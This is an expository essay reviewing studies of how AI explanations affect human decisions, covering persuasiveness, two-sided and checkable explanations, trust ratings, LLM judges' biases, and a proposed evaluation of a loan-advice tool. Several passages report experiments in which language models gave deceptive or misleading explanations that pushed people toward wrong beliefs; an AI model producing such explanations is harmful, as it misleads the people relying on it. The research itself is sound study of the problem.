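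Faithfulness can also be judged without an agreed right answer, because it depends on how the model reached its verdict. Engineers can replace "parasites" with "people" and see whether the advice changes. Faithfulness tests may still conflict, but the lack of an agreed label doesn't add to that problem. The moderator can also check whether the reasons support the conclusion. That check revealed the annotator's slip about the hunches.

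The remaining statement, that the post is hateful, becomes checkable if the platform defines "hateful" in its rules. The explanation should then say "hateful under our rules". People who think the rules are wrong can accept that this is true and still object to the decision. Similarly, a system can make its prediction about a clinical trial checkable by giving a probability. Nobody can check a 20% chance of success against one trial, but if the system gives that figure for 100 trials, about 20 of them should succeed.

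## Do more convincing explanations lead to better decisions?

A convincing explanation may persuade people to follow wrong advice as well as right advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by asking people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and to answer questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so the two together could be more accurate than either alone. One group of about 100 people saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups of about the same size also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short argument for the LSAT answer.

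Seeing the AI's answer and confidence helped people, but adding an explanation made no reliable difference to their accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of the answer were right 88%.

This average combines two opposite effects. Explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but tended to make them less accurate when it was wrong. For the LSAT, one of the researchers had written a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. A language model can now write such arguments in seconds, in whatever style its operator asks for.

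### Making the explanation more persuasive

For *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich and colleagues had GPT-4o predict whether people earned more than a certain income and whether students would pass a class. It also explained each prediction in a neutral, a persuasive and an extremely persuasive style. The 320 participants saw the prediction either alone or with one style of explanation. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

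Marusich and colleagues expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the four conditions (p = 0.44, meaning chance alone would produce differences at least this large 44% of the time). Reliance did differ (p = 0.03), but not in the expected order. It was clearly higher with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. There was weaker evidence that persuasive explanations also increased reliance, and it seemed to fall again with extremely persuasive ones.

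If we judge convincingness by what people do, the neutral explanations were the most convincing. Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme style contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so the styles differed in more than persuasiveness. Some readers may have reacted against the tone. The experiment shows what happens when a plain explanation accompanies a prediction, but it provides little evidence about explanations that people find much more convincing than a plain one.

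It may seem odd that people followed a fairly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate. Let m again be the AI's accuracy, and R and W the shares of right and wrong advice that people follow. In a yes-or-no decision,

accuracy = mR + (1 − m)(1 − W)

GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time. If an explanation raised both R and W by 5 percentage points, accuracy would rise by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, which would be hard to detect with 40 people per condition on each dataset. The gain would be smaller if W rose more than R, and would disappear if W rose about 2.3 times as much.

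Exploratory analyses by Marusich and colleagues suggest that people followed wrong AI predictions more often when they saw explanations, and that this increase was at least as large as the one for right predictions. People also took much longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% in the two persuasive conditions. The last difference could easily be due to chance, and all these analyses were chosen after the planned ones, so the results are better treated as ideas to test than as findings.

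### Arguments for and against

Another approach is to make the explanation less one-sided. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. They judged whether each of the AI's answers was right, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgement. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

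There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answer, and the second also saw the model's reasoning trace. The third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what many commercial products display. The fourth saw an explanation that argued for the answer, and the fifth saw one that argued both for and against it.

Palod and colleagues report precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half the answers were wrong, we can use these to calculate how often people accepted a wrong answer:

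W = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the one-sided explanation, this is 75.0% × 43.8 / 56.2, or about 58%.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 60% |

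(The acceptance rates that the paper gives directly differ from these by about a point.)

People accepted the fewest wrong answers with the two-sided explanation and the most with the one-sided one. Yet what Palod and colleagues call "false trust", the share of *accepted* answers that were wrong, was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at about 47%. That group accepted right and wrong answers at almost the same rate, so nearly half of the answers they accepted were wrong. The one-sided explanation led people to accept more wrong answers, but it increased their acceptance of right answers even more, so their false trust was lower, at 44%. The paper's own figures contradict its introduction, which states that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces increased false trust compared with no explanation.

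The table doesn't support Palod and colleagues' further conclusion that only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. With reasoning traces, people accepted many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones, and they made correct judgements just as often as with two-sided explanations. The traces made people more accepting and the two-sided explanations made them more cautious, but both groups accepted right answers about 21 points more often than wrong ones.

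The sample is too small to support firm conclusions about many of these differences. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the six-point difference between two-sided explanations and no explanation amounts to about six judgements. With samples of this size, chance alone can easily produce differences of up to 14 points, so it could also explain the 11-point difference between one-sided and two-sided explanations.

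The older experiment by Bansal and colleagues gives some reason to be cautious about two-sided explanations. In a pilot study with beer reviews, they highlighted either only the words that supported the AI's answer or both the words that suggested a positive review and those that suggested a negative one. Highlighting both sides made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but slightly less accurate overall than highlighting one. In the main study, which had far more data than Palod and colleagues had, the two approaches led to similar accuracy on all three tasks.

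They also tried showing people both sides only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but overall accuracy didn't improve. One possible reason is that the AI made some of its mistakes with high confidence, and people still saw only one side when it did.

### Explanations of false answers

The most worrying evidence comes from experiments in which the explanation supports a false claim. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after feedback from an AI. Some people saw only a verdict, such as "This is FALSE", while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were wrong, and the researchers call the explanations for those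 verdicts deceptive.

A wrong AI verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72 points. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not detectably less misled. People who trusted AI less were misled less by wrong verdicts without explanations, but trust did not detectably change the extra effect of a deceptive explanation.

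The paper's title refers to a different comparison, in which deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because deceptive explanations, like fake news, are more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that honest explanations had less room to change ratings. If someone already rates a true headline 4, an honest explanation can raise the rating by only one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by three. The comparison with bare verdicts avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that explanations can make wrong advice more harmful.

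An earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), includes a more hopeful result. When a deceptive explanation of a false headline didn't logically support its verdict, people believed the headline less, by 0.35 points. For example, one explanation defended a false headline about an event by describing a bus tour with a different name. A reader can notice that gap without knowing anything about either event. (The earlier version also covers trivia, but one of its "deceptive" examples is that a plane's black box is bright orange. This is true, so the headline results are safer to rely on.)

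People can notice such gaps only if they read the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed decisions by 283 people who predicted which students would drop out of university. Each participant first made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and sometimes an explanation of which facts had influenced it. The explanation was highlighting, a bar chart or a text, all with the same information.

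The text and the bar chart made people much more likely to switch to the AI's answer, while highlighting had no clear effect. Among people with no AI experience, those who saw the text switched in 77% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, but also in 73% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. People with AI experience were harder to convince and more selective, with rates of 51% and 37%.

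Few participants read the explanations in full. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of those shown the explanation did not follow it. The AI agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, so they had little reason to read on. Participants spent longer on explanations when the AI disagreed with them. Still, an explanation that convinces people almost as often when the advice is wrong as when it is right gives them very little help in telling right advice from wrong.

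### Explanations for radiologists

Experts might be harder to mislead. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. A control group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each.

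The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group, 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors notice the model's mistakes.

Spitzer and colleagues' other results suggest that doctors in the step-by-step group may have done better because they had better advice to follow. GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% for the bare diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list. In one check, they kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The doctors' accuracy was then 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the bare diagnosis, and step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant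 effect. They object that this check removes the cases in which AI support made the biggest difference. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage when they kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether the model was right.

The doctors' responses to wrong advice also cast doubt on the conclusion. They followed 30% of wrong diagnoses when they saw step-by-step reasoning and between 25% and 31% when they saw only the diagnosis, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped them catch more errors. The reasoning did better only than the list. When the list's first suggestion was wrong, doctors followed it 63% to 80% of the time. But the wrong diagnoses involved different patients in each format, and the list's mistakes may have been harder to spot.

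The result for the list still suggests that alternatives may not make people more critical, even doctors, who are trained to consider several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. Unlike a two-sided explanation, the list also doesn't include arguments against its first suggestion.

Other trials with doctors compare having a language model with not having one, so they don't show how much the model's explanations contributed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes one randomized study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, and a later one with a modest improvement.

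### Explanations that people can check

Explanations have improved decisions in some experiments. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) again uses LSAT questions, with a model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its prediction answered 48.5% of the questions correctly, and adding the model's probabilities didn't help. People given explanations written by a language model answered 72.5% correctly, much better than the predicting model alone. They agreed with 89.2% of its right answers and still found the right answer 47.5% of the time when it was wrong, both the highest figures of any group. People given explanations by experts answered only 55.5% correctly.

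Here the explanations increased reliance on right advice and helped people recover from wrong advice, so they were both convincing and useful. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people check whether the AI's answer is right.

Their clearest example is a maze. An AI's answer is that there is a way out, and its explanation is a line from the entrance to the exit. Finding a route may take a long time, but anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A person with this explanation can quickly accept the good routes and spend their effort on the mazes where the AI failed. They can therefore outperform an AI that is less accurate than they are. If the line crosses a wall, though, there may still be another way out.

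Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21, people who saw explanations did no better than the better of people alone and the AI alone. In another three they did better, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. In the remaining five, explanations led to better results than either people or the AI achieved alone. In all five, the explanations let people check the answer, such as a route through a maze or a passage that answers a factual question.

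The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the experiments' results when they decided which explanations were checkable. They also put the LSAT arguments from Bansal and colleagues in the uncheckable group. The newer LSAT result therefore either counts against the theory or shows that some written arguments are easier to check than others. The second reading is plausible because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of a good argument against the text.

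Checking the AI's advice also has to be worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI across five studies. How often people followed wrong advice depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake. If people weigh the effort in this way, the participants in the dropout study who ignored the hidden instruction were behaving sensibly, because reading an explanation of advice they already agreed with would have taken time and probably changed nothing.

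A fluent argument can even lead people to skip a check they could have made. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI-generated answers about a document were correct. Some had the full document, some had passages a search tool had picked from it, and others had a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages worked faster than those with the full document, at similar quality. People with the explanations were also fast, but they relied too much on the AI and were less accurate. This problem was worse for long answers, where there was more to check.

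Whether an explanation improves decisions seems to depend on whether it gives people evidence or a judgment of the evidence. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring "error verifiability", or how well a justification helps people judge whether an answer is correct. It reports that improving error verifiability requires outside information suited to the subject.

The fact-checking tool from the previous section fits this account. Its written explanations included facts from outside the article. *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas et al., 2024) compares how 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists used it. The crowdworkers were right 73% of the time alone and 82% with the tool, which was right only 75% of the time. The written explanations brought them close to the journalists' level. The journalists scored 88% alone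 and 89% with the tool, and the type of explanation made no difference to them, though only ten of them saw the written explanations. When the tool was wrong, the crowdworkers followed it more often than the journalists did, so the outside facts didn't fully protect people who knew less from its mistakes.

Lending falls between the maze and a pure forecast. The loan officer can't use an explanation to check whether the woman with the missed payment would default, but can check the missed payment against the card company's letter. That is enough to show that the main reason for the advice doesn't hold.

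### When convincing people makes decisions worse

A convincing explanation can support appropriate reliance by leading people to accept more of an AI's right advice without accepting more of its wrong advice. This is more likely when people can check the answer. More often, they accept more of both, and whether decisions improve depends on how often the AI is right and how serious each mistake is.

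Suppose accepting wrong advice is k times as harmful as rejecting right advice. If an explanation raises acceptance of right advice by ΔR and acceptance of wrong advice by ΔW, it does more good than harm when

m × ΔR > k × (1 − m) × ΔW

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and acceptance of wrong answers by about 5. If the AI is right half the time, the explanation does more good than harm as long as accepting a wrong answer is less than 2.8 times as bad as rejecting a right one. If the AI is right 90% of the time, that limit rises to about 25 times.

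The AI's accuracy also affects which explanation is best. The next table shows how often people would judge correctly if the acceptance rates from the experiment stayed the same while the AI became better or worse:

| What people see | AI right 30% of the time | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 51% | 54% | 59% |
| One-sided explanation | 52% | 58% | 72% |
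| Reasoning trace | 54% | 60% | 73% |
| Two-sided explanation | 58% | 60% | 66% |

The two-sided explanation is the best choice for an AI that is usually wrong. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, it does worse than the one-sided explanation, because people who see it reject too many right answers. Someone who accepted every answer from that AI would be right 90% of the time, better than all four groups. These figures are only illustrations, because people would probably accept more answers from an AI they had found reliable. But they show why an experiment in which the AI is wrong half the time can make caution look better than it would be in practice.

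The figures also don't justify making explanations as convincing as possible whenever the AI is good overall. If it does much worse on some types of case, such as loan applications from self-employed people, explanations that are equally convincing in every case will do harm in those ones.

A bank would find it hard to notice if more convincing explanations led its loan officers to make worse decisions. If officers accept more of the AI's recommendations after the bank introduces new explanations, its records will show the increase straight away. But the bank will never find out if some of those extra recommendations led officers to refuse loans to people who would have repaid them.

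## Can ratings replace measured effects?

The bank could ask its loan officers to rate the new explanations from 1 to 5. That would take an afternoon, while an experiment to test whether the officers make better decisions with them could take months. Researchers face the same choice, and most use some kind of score, which may come from users, from a formula that compares an explanation with human reasons or, increasingly, from a language model. These scores are proxy measures, which are easy to collect and stand in for something harder to measure.

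### What a rating can show

A rating is good evidence of how people experience an explanation. Officers, for example, are the best judges of whether a bar chart confuses them. Their opinion also matters in practice, because, as Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, people won't use a helpful explanation they dislike.

But people can find an explanation clear and still misunderstand it. Stumpf and colleagues therefore separate perceived understanding, which people report in a questionnaire, from actual understanding, which researchers test with questions that have right answers. An officer might feel sure they know why the network refused the woman with the missed payment, then wrongly predict its advice for the same file without the missed payment. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both, because overconfident people may rely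 on a system too much. In Hong and Roth's prediction test, explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy.

Ratings are weakest on what the rater can't observe, such as whether the network used the income a note mentions. An officer who followed wrong advice also usually doesn't find out, so the mistake can't lower the rating.

### Preferring one explanation and deciding better with another

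*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested two common shortcuts: asking people which explanations they trust and prefer, and having them predict the AI's answer instead of making the decision themselves.

Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients and explained its answers with either four similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognized. In one experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted what the AI would answer. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's answers with both kinds of explanation.

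| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Most people who predicted the AI's answers preferred the similar plates, while most who made the decisions preferred the list. Yet people who made the decisions caught far more of the AI's mistakes with the similar plates. A researcher who relied on the preferences of the people making decisions would have picked the list, even though they caught fewer mistakes with it. The prediction test would not have revealed the problem, because it found no difference in accuracy between the two explanations.

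People rated the AI as more helpful with explanations than without (3.78 against 3.26), and they did make more correct decisions with them (74% against 68%). Overall accuracy did not differ detectably between the two kinds of explanation, even though one led to less accurate decisions when the AI's advice was wrong. The ratings were misleading only about which kind helped people notice errors, which is what a bank would most want to know.

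Preferences also changed with how the researchers collected them. When 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made participants think harder about the explanations.

### High ratings for bad explanations

Experts may be better at rating explanations in their own field. In *Painting the black box white*, Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) asked 44 cardiology residents and specialists to read 20 electrocardiograms with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. A cardiologist wrote the explanations and made 40% of them wrong or not fully relevant. The doctors rated each explanation for comprehensibility, appropriateness (including correctness) and usefulness.

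The three ratings rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.86, even though a clear but wrong explanation should score high on comprehensibility and low on appropriateness. Cabitza and colleagues therefore averaged the ratings into one quality score. But the doctors may have formed a single impression of each explanation and reported it three times. The quality score was slightly higher for correct explanations than for wrong ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

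The score was more closely related to influence. Doctors who rated the explanations more highly also changed their diagnoses more often after seeing the AI's output (correlation 0.57). These ratings may therefore be a rough measure of convincingness, even though the questions were about other qualities.

Even that link can fail. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) had 80 people guess whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last. Participants then saw the answers of a simulated AI that was right half the time. Half of them also saw explanations that gave a randomly chosen line of the lyrics as the main reason for each answer, although the line had played no part in producing it.

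On a trust scale from −2 to 2, the median was −0.22 with these baseless explanations and −0.55 without them. But people with explanations didn't follow the AI more often. Both groups switched to its answer in about 8% of disagreements, and seven people with explanations switched at least once, compared with ten without. People with explanations were also more doubtful that the AI could pick the next Eurovision winner, even though their trust ratings were higher.

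Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, and no difference between the groups was statistically significant. The comments are more informative. Some explanations praised things like the singer's delivery, and none of the participants who commented pointed this out, although they knew that the AI had only the artist, the country and the lyrics.

In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), 205 participants each saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten answers were right and had ordinary explanations, while 30 were wrong and had misleading ones. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what that trust was based on.

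In about 65% of cases, participants said they relied on the explanation. Their average trust in those cases was 4.53 for misleading explanations of wrong answers and 4.59 for ordinary explanations of right ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. When participants relied on their own knowledge instead, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

The paper's summary that users trusted both kinds of explanation almost equally is therefore too broad. It holds for people who judged by the explanation, who have the least other information to go on. People also rated wrong answers much lower than right ones when the questions were easy (3.69 against 4.98). Fan and colleagues measured trust, not decisions, so the result doesn't show how many people would have acted on the wrong answers. But it shows that a bank can't use trust ratings to identify misleading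 explanations, at least if its officers have nothing else to check them against.

### What happens when developers tune to a score

Scoring explanations with a formula takes even less work than using a questionnaire. Schuff and colleagues studied HotpotQA, a public competition in which systems answer questions about Wikipedia articles and pick out the sentences that support each answer. The leaderboard ranks systems by how much their answers and supporting sentences overlap with the ones people marked.

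Seventy-five crowd workers rated ten systems from the leaderboard and five artificial ones to test whether this score matched users' opinions. They judged, for example, whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5. Scores for the answers tracked people's judgements of whether the answers were correct, but no score for the explanations tracked any particular human rating in the same way.

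The leaderboard score also became less informative over time. Among systems submitted within the same 12 months, its correlation with human ratings was moderately positive at first, then fell and became negative. Schuff and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A team trying to climb the leaderboard will adopt any change that increases overlap, whether or not it helps users.

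With ten real systems and five raters for each, this trend is only suggestive. The later systems' scores may also have been too close for their order to mean much. But the mechanism is plausible and doesn't depend on the kind of score. If the bank paid its supplier according to officers' ratings, the supplier would have a reason to make the explanations sound more confident, and the ratings could rise while the decisions got worse.

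Schuff and colleagues compared the formula with people's ratings, and the food experiment shows that such ratings may not match people's decisions. Even a formula that predicted ratings perfectly might therefore not predict decisions.

### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly have a language model do the rating. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early result that strong models agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time. That sounds reassuring, but two raters will often agree by luck. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models and found that agreement of about 85% on a popular set of chatbot answers corresponded to a chance-corrected score of only about 0.48. (Part of the gap probably comes from ties, which the 85% leaves out.)

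When one answer was objectively better, for example in mathematics or coding, the corrected scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The best judges can therefore recognize correct answers quite well, but a carelessly chosen judge may be not much better than chance.

Judging an explanation is a different task, and agreement with people depends a lot on the criterion. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) examines explanations of parts of neural networks. Its judges matched human annotators well on two measures of the final output (0.75 and 0.86), but less well on whether the plan for validating an explanation was sound (0.48). The annotators also agreed less with one another on that criterion. In a comparison using 24 explanations and 12 people, *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) reports good agreement on whether explanations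 of software failures gave the cause and a way to act on it, and weaker agreement on whether they were brief enough.

Results are worse for broader or more expert judgements. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) compares language models with a legal expert on whether a set of passages was enough to explain a human rights ruling. Agreement was at best fair, and with only 30 documents, even that estimate is unreliable. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), none of the three judge models' scores for self-explanations correlated significantly with the results of a user study. The highest correlation was 0.50, which might have been significant in a larger sample. On trustworthiness, two models' scores agreed closely but the third's were unrelated to theirs, so the result would have depended on which model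 the researchers used.

### Do the judges reward fluency?

A language model might give high marks to explanations that are well written but wrong. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes earlier work in which judges preferred eloquent but less accurate answers. Some biases have since weakened. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers and, for most models, only a small preference based on the order of the answers.

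Other biases remain in LLM judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five models chose text with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content 73% to 97% of the time. Two people who compared the same 30 pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also reports many kinds of bias in strong judges. A bank that used such a judge to compare two explanation tools might pick one just because it uses more bullet points.

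Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested whether judges notice changes that should matter. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than the evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the wording or format, while others changed the meaning, for example from "may improve performance in this basin" to a claim about all basins, or a claim that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance. Human annotators decided which edits made a claim overreach.

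When Chen and colleagues set the judges' cut-offs so that about 95% of harmless edits left the verdict unchanged, only 32% of the edits that mattered changed it. Judges were better at detecting when a claim had been extended to more cases than when it had been made more certain. This is a serious weakness for loan explanations, where changing "may not repay" to "will not repay" turns a reasonable worry into an unsupported prediction. This result also fits the clinical-trial demonstration, where a judge in the role of a lay user rated an unsound argument fairly sound.

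Asking judges a precise question helps. The best judge tested by Arunkumar V did very well when asked whether acting on an explanation would get a refused request approved. It seemed to do almost as well when asked about overall quality, but partly because it had just answered the question about approval. When it got each question separately, its ranking score for overall quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89, while its score for the approval question stayed at about 0.97. Leaving out each judge's own explanations made almost no difference in this test, although *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* lists a preference for their own writing among judges' known faults.

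The best judges do well when the question is specific and the material in front of them contains the answer, so they don't always reward fluency over correctness. However, a judge that reads only an explanation has no more access to the network's workings than the loan officer does. And if developers succeeded in training a judge to match human ratings, it would reproduce their faults, including similar marks for right and wrong explanations.

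### How to test a loan-advice tool

Suppose the bank is considering a tool with 30 inputs. A language model turns feature attributions into a short note for the loan officer and a letter for a refused applicant. The bank wants to know whether these explanations are good enough to use.

Stumpf and colleagues propose checking that an explanation is faithful and stable, and testing it on users only if it passes. This saves money, because changing inputs and rerunning a model is much cheaper than paying officers to take part in a study. But an unfaithful explanation might still help people decide, and the bank would never find out because it would reject the explanation before any officer saw it. That seems reasonable for lending, since applicants need the real reason if they want to dispute a refusal.

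The technical checks could look like this:

| Criterion | Measure | Comparison | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | How often the advice changes when engineers replace the inputs named in the note with typical values for applicants near the pass mark | The same number of randomly chosen inputs | The named inputs change the advice no more often than the random ones |
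| Stability | How often the main reason stays the same when income changes by $10 and the score doesn't change | The note for the original file | The main reason changes in more than 5% of files |
| Factuality | Share of statements that agree with the file and the bank's rules | A fixed template filled in from the same file | More false statements than in the template |
| Relevance to the applicant | How often the tool would recommend the loan after the applicant makes the changes that the letter suggests | The bank's current refusal letter | No more approvals than with the current letter |

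The bank has to set these limits before it sees any results. The 5% is only an example, and beating random inputs is an easy test, which the bank could make harder by adding a rival explanation method to the comparison. Stability isn't enough without the other checks, because notes that gave a missed payment as the reason in every case would be perfectly stable. A language model could check most of the statements for factuality, but the bank should first have two clerks check a sample by hand and compare their verdicts with the model's, using a score that corrects for chance agreement.

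If the tool passes, the bank can test it on officers. Stumpf and colleagues outline such a study for a nurse who must decide which of ten patients gets a free intensive-care bed. One group would see only the AI's recommendation, and other groups would also see an explanation. The AI would be right 80% of the time, because more mistakes might make participants unrealistically suspicious of it.

The bank could assign its officers at random to three groups. The first sees only the advice, the second also sees the tool's notes, and the third sees baseless notes that are just as long and fluent, as in the Eurovision study. Without the third group, the bank couldn't tell whether officers responded to the content of the notes or just to having something to read. All the files are old, so no applicant is affected, and the bank would tell the officers about the baseless notes afterwards.

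Each officer decides 40 cases. In 32 of them, a past borrower's record shows that the advice was right. In the other eight, the engineers have planted a wrong entry that is contradicted by a document in the file, like the card company's letter. Correcting the entry would change the advice. As in the test with scrambled incomes, the bank knows which advice is wrong, but the result only covers this kind of mistake.

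| Criterion | Measure | Comparison | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the officer | Correct answers about whether fixing a particular entry would change the advice | Advice only | No more correct answers than with advice only |
| Convincingness | Share of all advice that officers follow | Advice only | Officers follow no more advice than with advice only |
| Appropriate reliance | Cost of following wrong advice and rejecting right advice | Advice only, and baseless notes | The cost is no lower than in both of the other groups |
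| Perceived clarity and satisfaction | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Baseless notes | Lower ratings than the baseless notes |

Stumpf and colleagues would have participants decide once before they see the advice. The bank can skip this step because it assigned officers to groups at random, so any difference in how often the groups follow the advice comes from the notes or from chance. Skipping it also keeps the test closer to normal work. The officers should answer the questions about particular entries after making all their decisions, so that the questions don't prompt them to read the notes more carefully than usual.

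The criteria should be measured separately because a tool can pass one and fail another. Suppose the advice is right in 32 of 40 cases. Officers who see only the advice follow it 80% of the time when it is right and 50% when it is wrong. Officers who also see the notes follow it 90% and 70% of the time. The notes are convincing, since they raise the share of all advice followed from 74% to 86%, and they reduce mistakes from 10.4 to 8.8. But if following wrong advice costs the bank three times as much as rejecting right advice, the total cost rises from 18.4 to 20 units. The tool then fails on reliance, even if every officer rates its clarity 5 out of 5.

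A study like this needs a lot of officers. Suppose the bank wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in how often officers follow wrong advice. With the usual threshold for statistical significance, the number of decisions about wrong advice in each group must be about

n = 7.84 × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6] / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

If each officer has eight such cases, each group needs 48 officers, and somewhat more in practice because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other. Few banks could spare 150 loan officers. A smaller bank could plant more errors, which would make the test less realistic, or share the study with other banks that use the same tool.

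Once a bank has run the study, it could test its ratings by comparing several versions of the notes and checking whether those rated higher, by officers or by a language model, also led to less costly decisions. If they did, the bank could use ratings to screen small changes to the notes. It would still need to repeat the experiment from time to time, especially if the supplier had started using the same ratings to improve the tool.
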